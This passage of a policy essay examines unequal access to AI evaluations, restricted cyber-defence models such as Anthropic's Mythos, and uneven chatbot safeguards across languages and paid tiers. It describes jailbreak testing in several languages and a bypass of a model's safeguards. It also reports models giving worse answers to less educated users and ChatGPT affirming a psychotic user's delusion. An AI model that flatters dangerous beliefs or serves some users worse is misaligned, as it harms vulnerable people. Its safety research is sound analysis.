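Brundage and colleagues explain that specialist evaluators choose their work partly by how risky a system is and how much they expect to learn from it, which favours frontier developers. A small developer can run free tools such as Inspect, and can test cheaply if its product only answers questions. Researchers have found that 100 questions can stand in for the 14,000 in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, with an error of about 2%. Tests of agents are harder to shrink, and Hugging Face reports savings by a factor of about three and a half at most.

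The hospital's position is different because it did not build the model. Suppose it buys a chatbot to help nurses decide which patients to see first. Its clinicians can write a few hundred realistic cases and check the answers, and they know things the developer doesn't, such as how local patients describe chest pain. But the hospital can't see how the developer trained the model. Kalkar and colleagues write that organisations in its position rarely get the information they need for a full evaluation. The vendor may also change the model without telling anyone, which would make the hospital's results out of date.

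Relying on a vendor for data can cause problems even for a public body with legal powers. Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside company for data about the algorithmic system it used. When the state's auditors asked for that data, the agency failed to provide it completely and on time, which delayed later audits. A large hospital group might avoid this by making access to test results a condition of the contract, but a small clinic will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give some technical information to the companies that build products on them, but that information may still not reach the hospitals that use those products.

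A government without an AI safety institute relies mainly on what others publish. The ten members of the international network of these institutes, which include Kenya and Singapore as well as the United States and Britain, have run joint tests. But governments rarely publish reports of their testing, although Brundage and colleagues single out Britain for publishing a relatively large amount. They also knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release, so a country whose ministries use Chinese models has fewer findings to rely on. It can download and examine the open-weight models if it has staff with the expertise.

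Some of this inequality is reasonable. If specialists are scarce and the most capable models could do the most damage, then the danger argument is right and specialists should test those models first. The hospital needs clinicians and statisticians, among others, and would have little use for a biological weapons expert. It mainly lacks information, which the vendor could share.

### Who pays the evaluator

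A developer that pays for its own evaluation can usually choose the evaluator, which gives the evaluator a reason to please the developer. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to judge how safe their securities were, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

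Evaluators can have a financial incentive to be lenient. Leading developers release a model about every two months, so one client could mean six jobs a year. Suppose an evaluator makes $300,000 on each job, or $1.8 million a year, and an unfavourable report would create a 50% chance of losing the client. That report would then cost it $900,000 a year on average. Suppose also that missing a serious problem would cost it $10 million in lost business if anyone found out, and that the chance of this is 5%. Leniency would then cost it $500,000 on average, which is less than it would lose by being honest.

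Reputation has the opposite effect. A developer that wants to reassure customers or regulators should prefer a strict evaluator, because they are unlikely to trust one that passes everyone. This works best when mistakes are discovered quickly. In the example, the evaluator would earn more by being honest if the chance of discovery were above 9%. A hospital would soon notice that a certified chatbot gave bad advice, but a missed weakness in a safeguard against biological weapons might not be discovered for years.

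Barnes writes that METR has not accepted money from frontier developers for running evaluations, and METR says that it cannot take donations from their employees either. But METR still needs developers to give it access. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this led to short testing windows and limited access.

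In October 2026, Anthropic gave a six-member METR team access similar to an employee's, and it cannot veto what the team publishes (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). METR can therefore publish what it finds, but it has no guarantee of access next year. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

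Gyges is right that METR, unlike a bank regulator, cannot compel a company to open its books. Its work can still be useful, because an evaluator without legal powers can publish a damaging finding, and people would notice if the company then threw the evaluator out. This check is weaker before publication, when an evaluator may soften a sentence or leave a question unasked and nobody outside will know.

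Evaluators have proposed rules for themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes minimum conditions that cover access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. Disclosure also helps, because readers can then take an evaluator's payments into account. For example, Epoch AI's *Support us* lists the research group's larger paid projects, including a mathematics benchmark it developed for OpenAI and model evaluations for Google DeepMind.

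A more thorough remedy is to have companies pay into a common fund and let an independent administrator pick and pay the evaluators, so that developers no longer choose their own. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require this, while Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund that frontier companies would set up themselves. Even Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better than its own payments to Accenture, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. There is little evidence yet about which arrangement works best, and Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend one.

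### Six companies and their auditors

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that included a promise of independent audits. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. It had no deadlines until December 3, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31. The auditor is "to monitor model safety", according to the White House (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Each company is also to have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing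 any work.

The commitment could leave less testing for everyone else. If each of the six companies wanted a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people, about twice the staff that Apollo Research had in January. Those 36 would be a noticeable share of the few hundred specialists, and nobody can train more by the end of the month. An Illinois law will add to demand from 2028 by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year.

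The amount of auditing capacity the six companies use depends on how strictly they interpret the word "auditor". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord does not define who may do the work or what makes them independent. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these terms undefined. A company that hires a general consulting firm for a narrow review will barely affect the supply of specialists, but it will learn less.

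Hospitals and small developers had little access to METR before, so they would not lose it. They are more likely to be affected through consulting firms, which also serve ordinary businesses and might move their best AI staff to the larger contracts. Developers just behind the frontier that did not sign, such as the French company Mistral, are also likely to lose out, even though, by the danger argument, everyone has a reason to want their models tested.

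The commitment also has an offsetting benefit. In January, Brundage and colleagues counted Meta and xAI among the developers that had used outside testing inconsistently. The commitment now covers both, xAI as part of SpaceX. If some specialists move from a third review of a well-tested model to a first review of a poorly tested one, the public is probably safer.

### The case for a paid market

Large contracts can create evaluation capacity as well as use it up. If Anthropic and Accenture invest what they expect to, they will together spend about $400 million a year on evaluation, several times the budget of Britain's institute. Donations have kept outside testing going so far, but Tech Policy Press calls them unpredictable and too small. Young researchers are also more likely to train as evaluators if they can expect steady, well-paid jobs. Financial auditing grew into a very large profession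 this way, once companies had good reasons to buy it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* recommends measures to support a market for evaluation, while recognising the conflicts of interest that arise when companies assess their own models.

Prices may also fall. Cottier found that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance had dropped by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. At the slowest rate, a test that costs $2,829 on one of today's best models would cost about $314 a year later on a new model of equal ability. This would help small developers, whose models are often about as good as last year's best. It would help much less with the newest models, which tend to use more computing power, and it would not reduce the cost of hiring experts.

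Many small models may not need much testing. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the need depends on what a system does, so the same model might need an independent evaluation when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. A start-up whose chatbot recommends recipes can reasonably do without a specialist, but by the same reasoning the hospital needs one, however small or old its chatbot's model is.

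A market will mostly supply the tests that customers want, and they rarely want tests of whether a model helps people with weapons. Customers also have little reason to publish the results they paid for. Hugging Face says that a developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay for overlapping tests of the same model, because most published results have too little detail for others to build on. If ten hospitals each spent $50,000 testing the same chatbot on the same kinds of patient, they would spend $500,000 on findings that one of them could have shared with the rest for almost nothing. But each hospital would rather use another's results than pay for its own test, which is one argument for testing at public expense.

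## Who gets AI tools for cyber defence

Developers also decide who may use their most capable models for defence. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and ways to exploit them. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing but did not release the model to the public.

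Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. The named partners included one bank but no hospitals, power companies or government agencies. Spain's central bank described the programme as invite-only access for a small group of US firms (Banco de España, *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security*, 2026).

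Anthropic restricted the model because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. A zero-day is a flaw that a program's developers don't know about. A defender who finds one reports it so the developers can fix it, while an attacker can use it to break in. By April the model had found thousands of serious zero-days, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

If Anthropic had sold the model to everyone at once, attackers and defenders would have started searching for flaws on the same day. Defenders would have had more to do, because they must write a fix and get people to install it, whereas an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Early access gives some defenders time to fix flaws before an attacker with an equally good model can use them.

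### How access widened

Organisations outside the programme spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and health care. The company said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that an attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

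This rule makes sense when only a few organisations can take part, because repairing software that millions of people use protects all of them. But it puts a water company with 50,000 customers near the end of the queue, even if its systems are in much worse condition. Outsiders also cannot check how the rule was applied, because Anthropic declined to name the new members (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026)). The *Financial Times* reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

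A week later Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, with safeguards that blocked security work an attacker could also use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

In August Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's results to companies that could not use the model directly. According to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers could have the model scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes. They could not ask it to write an attack. This arrangement depends on customers scanning only code they own, because a list of unfixed flaws in someone else's software would also help an attacker.

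Since October 6, security workers have been able to apply for direct access at one of three levels under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | Target of two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Target of two weeks, currently longer |
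| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | No target; the US government takes part in the review |

Access was by invitation only at first, but six months later an independent researcher could apply with a passport and a subscription. The price also fell. Once the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. The current version costs $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

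Some barriers remain. People on Anthropic's free plan cannot apply, and organisations must already have certain security controls, such as logins that require more than a password. Organisations whose security is too poor to qualify may be among those that most need help. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### What OpenAI offered and what Europe obtained

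OpenAI restricted access to its strongest cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, through a similar programme called Daybreak. Axios reported that OpenAI vetted security researchers and organisations before letting them use its less restricted models.

Neither company initially gave institutions in the European Union (EU) access to its model. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, reports in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that access went first mainly to US institutions and then to a few other jurisdictions. Both programmes later admitted some EU institutions, though not from every member state.

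During the wait, the European Commission and European finance ministers petitioned Anthropic without success, according to CPO Magazine. OpenAI, meanwhile, said it would make GPT-5.5 available to dozens of organisations in the EU. Having a second supplier therefore gave Europe some protection against exclusion by the first, but this is limited because both are American and the US government can restrict them both.

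Britain's government had access to Mythos Preview for testing. Its AI Security Institute found that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. Testing helps a government judge how serious the threat is, but it does not find the flaws in a particular bank's software.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the eurozone's largest banks, planned to encourage US lenders that had the model to share their findings with European banks that did not, according to FStech's *ECB summons bank leaders to urgent meeting on AI-driven cybersecurity risks*. One of these lenders, JPMorgan Chase, has a subsidiary under ECB supervision.

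Sharing could work well for flaws in software that many banks use, because knowledge of a flaw is non-rival. An American bank also has some reason to help, since a failure at one bank can spread to others through payments and loans. But if a bank in Portugal wrote its own program for approving loans, an American bank would have no flaws in that program to share, because it would never have scanned it.

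### The export controls of June 2026

Even the organisations that Anthropic had chosen could lose access. On June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

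According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive did not explain the security concern in detail, but Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them.

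Anthropic then tested other models on the same flaws and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find them all. If that is right, the order took a tool away from defenders while attackers could still get the same capability elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, although it also said that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested its safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

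American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. On June 26 the US government let Anthropic restore it to a group of them, reportedly about 100, that operate or defend critical infrastructure (Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026)). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was then still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to the other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

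The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it showed other countries how little control they had over their access. A hospital in Germany could meet all of Anthropic's conditions and still lose the model in an evening because of a decision in Washington. The ESRB concluded that the EU cannot count on early access to future models. It listed Mistral as the only prominent EU developer that might build models of this kind.

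Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so under a law with clear and transparent procedures. This is a fair criticism of an order that arrived late on a Friday without detailed reasons. Much of it also applies to how Anthropic chose its partners, since no law governed the choice and outsiders could not inspect it. Unlike Anthropic, the government is accountable to its voters, but it is not accountable to people in other countries, such as Germany.

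### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic reported in an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found about 400 such flaws in its own systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

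Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use, and gave more detailed figures for them. The table covers only serious flaws.

| Stage, as of May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

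Not every row is a subset of the one above, because the reported flaws include some that maintainers had asked to receive before anyone checked them. Maintainers had fixed about 14% of the serious flaws they knew about, and about 1% of the possible serious flaws the model had flagged. Two weeks later, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the totals at 1,596 flaws reported and 97 fixed.

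The numbers are low partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and much of that period remained. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed some repairs. But Anthropic also acknowledged a shortage of people. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already struggling with worthless AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

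Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, fixed more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale. Those flaws may have been less serious on average, so the totals are not directly comparable. Even so, they suggest that having engineers to make repairs can matter more than having the best model.

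A maintainer's time is rival, like an evaluator's, and a better search tool uses it up faster. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations at the launch and promised another $35 million in August, in the form of credits for using its models. Credits can help because the models can also write fixes and sort reports, but they do not pay volunteers for the time they spend checking whether a suggested fix breaks something else.

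### Who benefits from a fix

A fix to widely used software is available even to people who have never heard of Project Glasswing. How much it helps them depends on where the flaw is.

| Where the flaw is | Who can find it without the user's help | What the user must still do |
|---|---|---|
| A browser that updates itself | Its developer | Almost nothing |
| A program on a company's servers | Its developer, or anyone scanning open-source code | Test and install the fix |
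| An old device that no longer gets updates | The developer of the shared code inside it | Replace the device |
| Software written for one bank or ministry | Probably nobody | Scan it, or pay someone to |

People browsing the web at home gained almost as much from Mozilla's early access to the model as they would have if Mozilla had given it to them. A bank with private software gained much less, and being excluded hurt it most if it had engineers ready to fix the flaws the model would have found.

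Installing fixes is hard even for large organisations. The ESRB warned that AI could cut the time between the discovery of a flaw and its widespread use by attackers from weeks to hours. Banks cannot easily respond that quickly, because regulations require them to test changes before making them, and a hasty update can stop payments. In its latest annual review, the ECB found cyber and other IT deficiencies at 92% of the lenders it examined (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). According to CyberScoop, a joint report by three security groups predicted that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

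*Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*, published by the ECB in November 2026, analyses how AI changes the balance between attackers and banks. It predicts that attackers will have the advantage, at least for now, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). Cheap AI agents make attacks easier to launch. Defenders have to pay for the most advanced models and follow rules on using them, and regulation slows their decisions. Even a well-protected bank is at risk from unequal access to those models and from its dependence on a few outside technology providers.

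The ECB's evidence on model capabilities is more informative than its evidence on attacks. The attack records come from a database that leaves out many ransomware cases, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment. The database also broadened its inclusion rules in 2023, which may explain part of the later rise in recorded attacks.

Small lenders have a further disadvantage because many security costs are fixed. Suppose a lender needs three engineers, at a total of $300,000 a year, to confirm flaws and install fixes. That is 0.01% of revenue for a bank that takes in $3 billion a year, but 30% for a savings cooperative in Malawi that takes in $1 million. Even if the cooperative paid a tenth of those wages, it would spend 3% of its revenue. The ESRB made the same general point about less well-equipped institutions in Europe, and lenders in poorer countries are likely to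 have even fewer specialists to hire.

The cooperative would gain little from its own Mythos account because nobody there could act on the results. A security firm that did the work for many lenders at once would help more. Anthropic's October rules allow this if the firm gets approval and its staff review everything before customers receive it. The ESRB similarly suggested extending existing schemes in which financial institutions share defence work.

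Poorer countries could also use cheap Chinese models, many of which are free to download. The ECB paper treats these models partly as a threat, because attackers can use them too. But a central bank in a low-income country could run one on its own computers to scan local banking software, without asking a foreign company or government for permission.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Software flaws can usually be fixed, but a flaw in the mathematics behind encryption can make the whole method unsafe. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found such weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

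Both companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. The public therefore cannot tell how long the companies and the government had known about the findings when, on December 2, officials urged a faster move to new standards.

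The replacement, by contrast, is a public good that anyone can use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has published standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. These standards rest on different mathematics, and the newly found weaknesses do not affect them. Knowledge of the weaknesses is closer to a club good, but a bank in Kenya can replace the old methods without it.

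Knowing which methods are affected would still help organisations, because those that know can replace their weakest systems first. The companies did not name the methods in their statement, so most organisations do not know. A government with the details might also be tempted to use them to read other countries' messages, which gives those countries a reason to want more than a general warning.

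Replacement also takes staff and time. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but are now aiming for the first half of 2027. Smaller organisations will mostly have to wait for their software suppliers, and those with old or locally written systems will probably be last.

The companies have a good argument for withholding their methods, because nobody can repair the affected cryptography quickly and the methods would help attackers immediately. They have a weaker argument for withholding the dates of discovery, which would help outsiders judge whether the companies and the government acted promptly. The companies may fear that precise dates would reveal how capable their unreleased models are.

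### Whether the restriction was justified

Restricting Mythos made sense only if it was better than what attackers already had. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and he calls the programme a "fantastic PR move". He also finds it suspicious that so few of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic would not release the details.

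The evidence suggests that the latest restricted models outperform earlier models on difficult tasks. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The European Systemic Risk Board reported that models from late 2025 completed 34% of it on average, while the latest restricted models could complete all of it with the same budget. Anthropic says Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

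Schneier's case is stronger for easier tasks. Weaker models found the flaws that led to the export controls. According to the ECB analysis, Chinese models matched Mythos on simpler security tests within four months of its April release, but only the most advanced models could pass the harder tests. The restriction therefore probably delayed attackers mainly in finding subtle flaws.

How useful a head start is depends on whether defenders can finish their work before it ends. They have enough time if

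*F* + *R* + *I* < *H*

where *F* is the time needed to find and confirm a flaw, *R* the time to write a fix, *I* the time to install it, and *H* the length of the head start. Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. If finding it took 10 days and installing the fix took 30, the total would be 54 days. The table assumes that the head start on simpler flaws ended in early August, four months after the launch.

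| Group | Earliest access to Mythos | Head start on simpler flaws |
|---|---|---|
| First partners | April 7 | About 120 days |
| Organisations added in June | June 2 | At most about 65 days |
| Business customers scanning their code | August 21 | None |
| Individuals and small firms with direct access | October 6 | None |

The first partners had time to go through the whole process twice. The June group had just enough time to finish it once, if the export controls did not interrupt its work. Organisations admitted later had no head start on simpler flaws in their private systems, although they benefited from fixes to shared software and could already use weaker models.

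Security researchers normally wait until a flaw is fixed before publishing it, because publishing sooner would put everyone who uses the software at risk. This partly answers Schneier's complaint about missing details. For many flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, that will let it prove later what it knew in April. Outsiders can't use the hashes to check Anthropic's totals in the meantime, but the company could have had an independent auditor confirm them without publishing any flaw.

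Critics of the restriction have a stronger case about who chose the members. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and people to need tools like this, but by June about 200 organisations had them. Starting with the makers of shared software was reasonable. Excluding European banks that had private systems to scan and staff to repair them for so long is harder to justify, especially as JPMorgan Chase had the model from the first day. The weakest-link argument also applies to banks, since weak security at one can endanger others.

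Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be best suited to run such work. The body could publish its criteria and hear appeals from organisations it turned down. It would still need the developers' cooperation, and the US government could overrule its decisions about American models through an export order.

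## Unequal protection for the users of AI models

Most people will never apply for a restricted cyber model. They use a chatbot with whatever safeguards its developer has built in. Those safeguards are a club good for the product's users, like a film in a cinema, except that some users may get much better protection than others. How well a safeguard works can depend on the user's language, country and age, on which model answers, and perhaps on whether the user pays.

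The remedy for unequal protection depends on its cause. If developers charge for better protection, someone else could pay for the users who can't. If developers have neglected some users, they need a reason to start protecting them. And if they deliberately treat a group differently, as they do with teenagers, a remedy is needed only if the difference is unjustified.

### Safeguards in ten languages

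*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by official bodies from eight countries and the European Union, all participants in the international network of AI safety institutes. The testers translated all or part of a set of 699 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, breaches of intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards.

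The testers gave these prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and reported the results without revealing which was which. People fluent in each language then judged whether each answer was safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers passed and 73.7% of the other's. Most other languages did slightly worse than English, but none by more than about 10–15%. A user's choice between these two models therefore mattered about as much as the user's language.

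Some results were much weaker than the averages. For jailbreak attempts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same category of harm. In several languages, the models gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions.

The models did not always score highest in English. On privacy, one model scored about 8% lower in English than in its best other language, and the other about 14% lower. Comparing English with the best of several languages exaggerates the difference, since one of them was likely to score well by luck. The models were as likely to fail a prompt only in English as only in Cantonese. But the Cantonese prompts covered just privacy and intellectual property, and safeguards for intellectual property were the strongest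 in most languages.

Small differences in these results could be due to chance. The reported results come from a single run in each language, and most categories had 100 prompts. If a model's true success rate is 80%, chance can move its score on 100 prompts by about 8 points in either direction. Both models also date from 2024.

More recent publications suggest that the problem persists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations* (July 2026) acknowledges that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in languages with little training data and in prompts that mix languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026), a review, cites another 2026 paper's conclusion that safeguards "weaken sharply" in the same two situations. These general statements do not show how large the gap is in today's best models.

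The Forum's brief concerns weapons and advanced cyberattacks, where a weak safeguard in one language can endanger people who don't speak it. Most other harms from weak safeguards in a language fall on the people who speak it.

### Why English safeguards carry over poorly

*The Language Barrier* (2024) shows where the gap can come from by comparing Meta's Llama 2 model before and after its safety training. It tests the model with harmful requests in five languages with plenty of training data (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five with little (Mongolian, Kamba, Igbo, Hausa and Urdu).

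| Share of answers that were harmful | Languages with much data | Languages with little data |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| After safety training | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Before safety training, the model gave harmful answers at almost the same rate in both groups of languages. The training lowered that rate by 42 percentage points in the first group but only 23 in the second, so most of the gap came from the training working better in some languages than in others.

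The researchers also trained the original model themselves, using only English examples. The share of harmful answers in English fell from 86% to 43%, while the average for the five languages with little data stayed at about 80%. Llama 2 is an old model, so its rates are weak evidence about current products, but the experiment shows that a developer cannot assume a safeguard taught in English will work in other languages.

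The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much attention it gets. Cantonese has over 85 million native speakers, but Vij and colleagues knew of only one open-weight model whose documentation lists it as supported. This is partly because Cantonese is mainly a spoken language with no standard written form. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* reports that when Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications on multilingual AI safety in 2025, they found a persistent and growing gap in which languages researchers study. This gap makes failures in neglected languages less likely to be discovered.

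Good tests also need native speakers, because a literally translated prompt may no longer test anything. One prompt in the joint exercise was about copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese answers were judged by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the poem's copyright expired in 2016, so helping with the request no longer breached copyright. Although several governments took part, most languages had only a few people to check the answers.

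Developers can save money by using an AI model to grade answers, but the grader may be weak in the language too. In the joint test, the AI grader disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful content, which the grader marked as safe. Such mistakes make a model look safer than it is, so a developer that relied on the grader might see no reason to improve its Japanese safeguards.

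*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for judging safety by whether the model refuses. They miss cases in which the model goes along with a user's dangerous belief, and they can mistake poor grammar for bad behaviour. Vij and colleagues ran into the second problem in Telugu, where one answer was so garbled that they could only guess at a translation. Such an answer is useless to a criminal, but also to someone in a crisis.

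Neglect explains the language gap better than price does. Paying for a subscription does not improve a model's Kiswahili, and the developers' own industry body has described the problem. Each language requires spending on translators, testers and training examples, and a developer will probably spend first where it has the most paying customers. That is a good reason to start with some languages before others, but a weaker excuse for neglecting Japanese, which has a large and wealthy market.

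### Education, fluency and country

Two people who both write in English may also get different answers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan et al., 2024) compared the answers several models gave when told about different users. Every model did worse for users with less formal education or weaker English, and the drop was largest for users with both. Among users from outside the United States, more education removed much of the difference.

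Anthropic's Claude withheld information from less educated users more often. Refusing a harmless question does not protect anyone, so a safeguard can be unequal by being either too strict or too weak for some users.

The researchers suspect that training on people's preferences may reward a model for giving less accurate answers to users who seem less educated. If so, this is neglect, since no developer intended it. But an explicit description of a user is a cruder signal than the spelling and phrasing from which a model might guess a real user's background. The results also come from models on sale in 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

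A user's country matters in more mundane ways. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, ChatGPT refers suicidal users in the United States to the 988 hotline and those in Britain to the Samaritans, but users elsewhere to a website that lists helplines. A person in Malawi therefore has to take an extra step to reach a helpline in a crisis. Adding the right number for each country would take little work, though someone would have to keep the list up to date.

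Laws that protect people's data can also delay other protections for them. When OpenAI introduced a system for guessing which users are under 18, it said in *Our approach to age prediction* that the EU would get it some weeks later because of regional requirements.

### Free and paid versions

Only a direct comparison can establish whether paying users get better protection, since a higher price does not show that a version is safer. Shen, Hamati and colleagues made such a comparison in August 2025 and published it in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026 as *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*. They wrote 79 messages containing signs of psychosis, such as paranoia or delusions of grandeur, and 79 ordinary messages of similar length and style, and sent each one to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians who did not know which version had answered then rated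 each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

In one message, the writer said that a "cosmic council" had appointed them to guide humanity, and asked what to do first. ChatGPT called this an incredible and profound calling and listed priorities, in a reply quoted by Gratzer, a psychiatrist who summarised the study.

| Version | Odds of a worse rating for a psychotic message, compared with an ordinary one | 95% confidence interval |
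|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Auto (paid default) | 9 times | 4 to 21 |
| GPT-4o (previous paid default) | 14 times | 6 to 37 |
| Free, without an account | 43 times | 18 to 113 |

The intervals overlap, but the researchers also compared the versions directly and found that a psychotic message multiplied the odds of a worse rating by about 26 in the free version and 8.5 in GPT-5. Odds make the difference sound larger than it is. If 2% of ordinary messages got a poor reply, those figures would mean a poor reply to about 35% of psychotic messages in the free version and 15% in GPT-5, both of which would be alarming rates.

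Paying did not guarantee better protection. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told The Washington Times (2026) that the only meaningful difference was between GPT-5 and the free version. The older paid model, GPT-4o, was not clearly better than the free version, so the advantage seems to have come from GPT-5 and not from the subscription. The study tested the free version available without logging in, and people with free accounts may have had a different one. OpenAI has since replaced its models.

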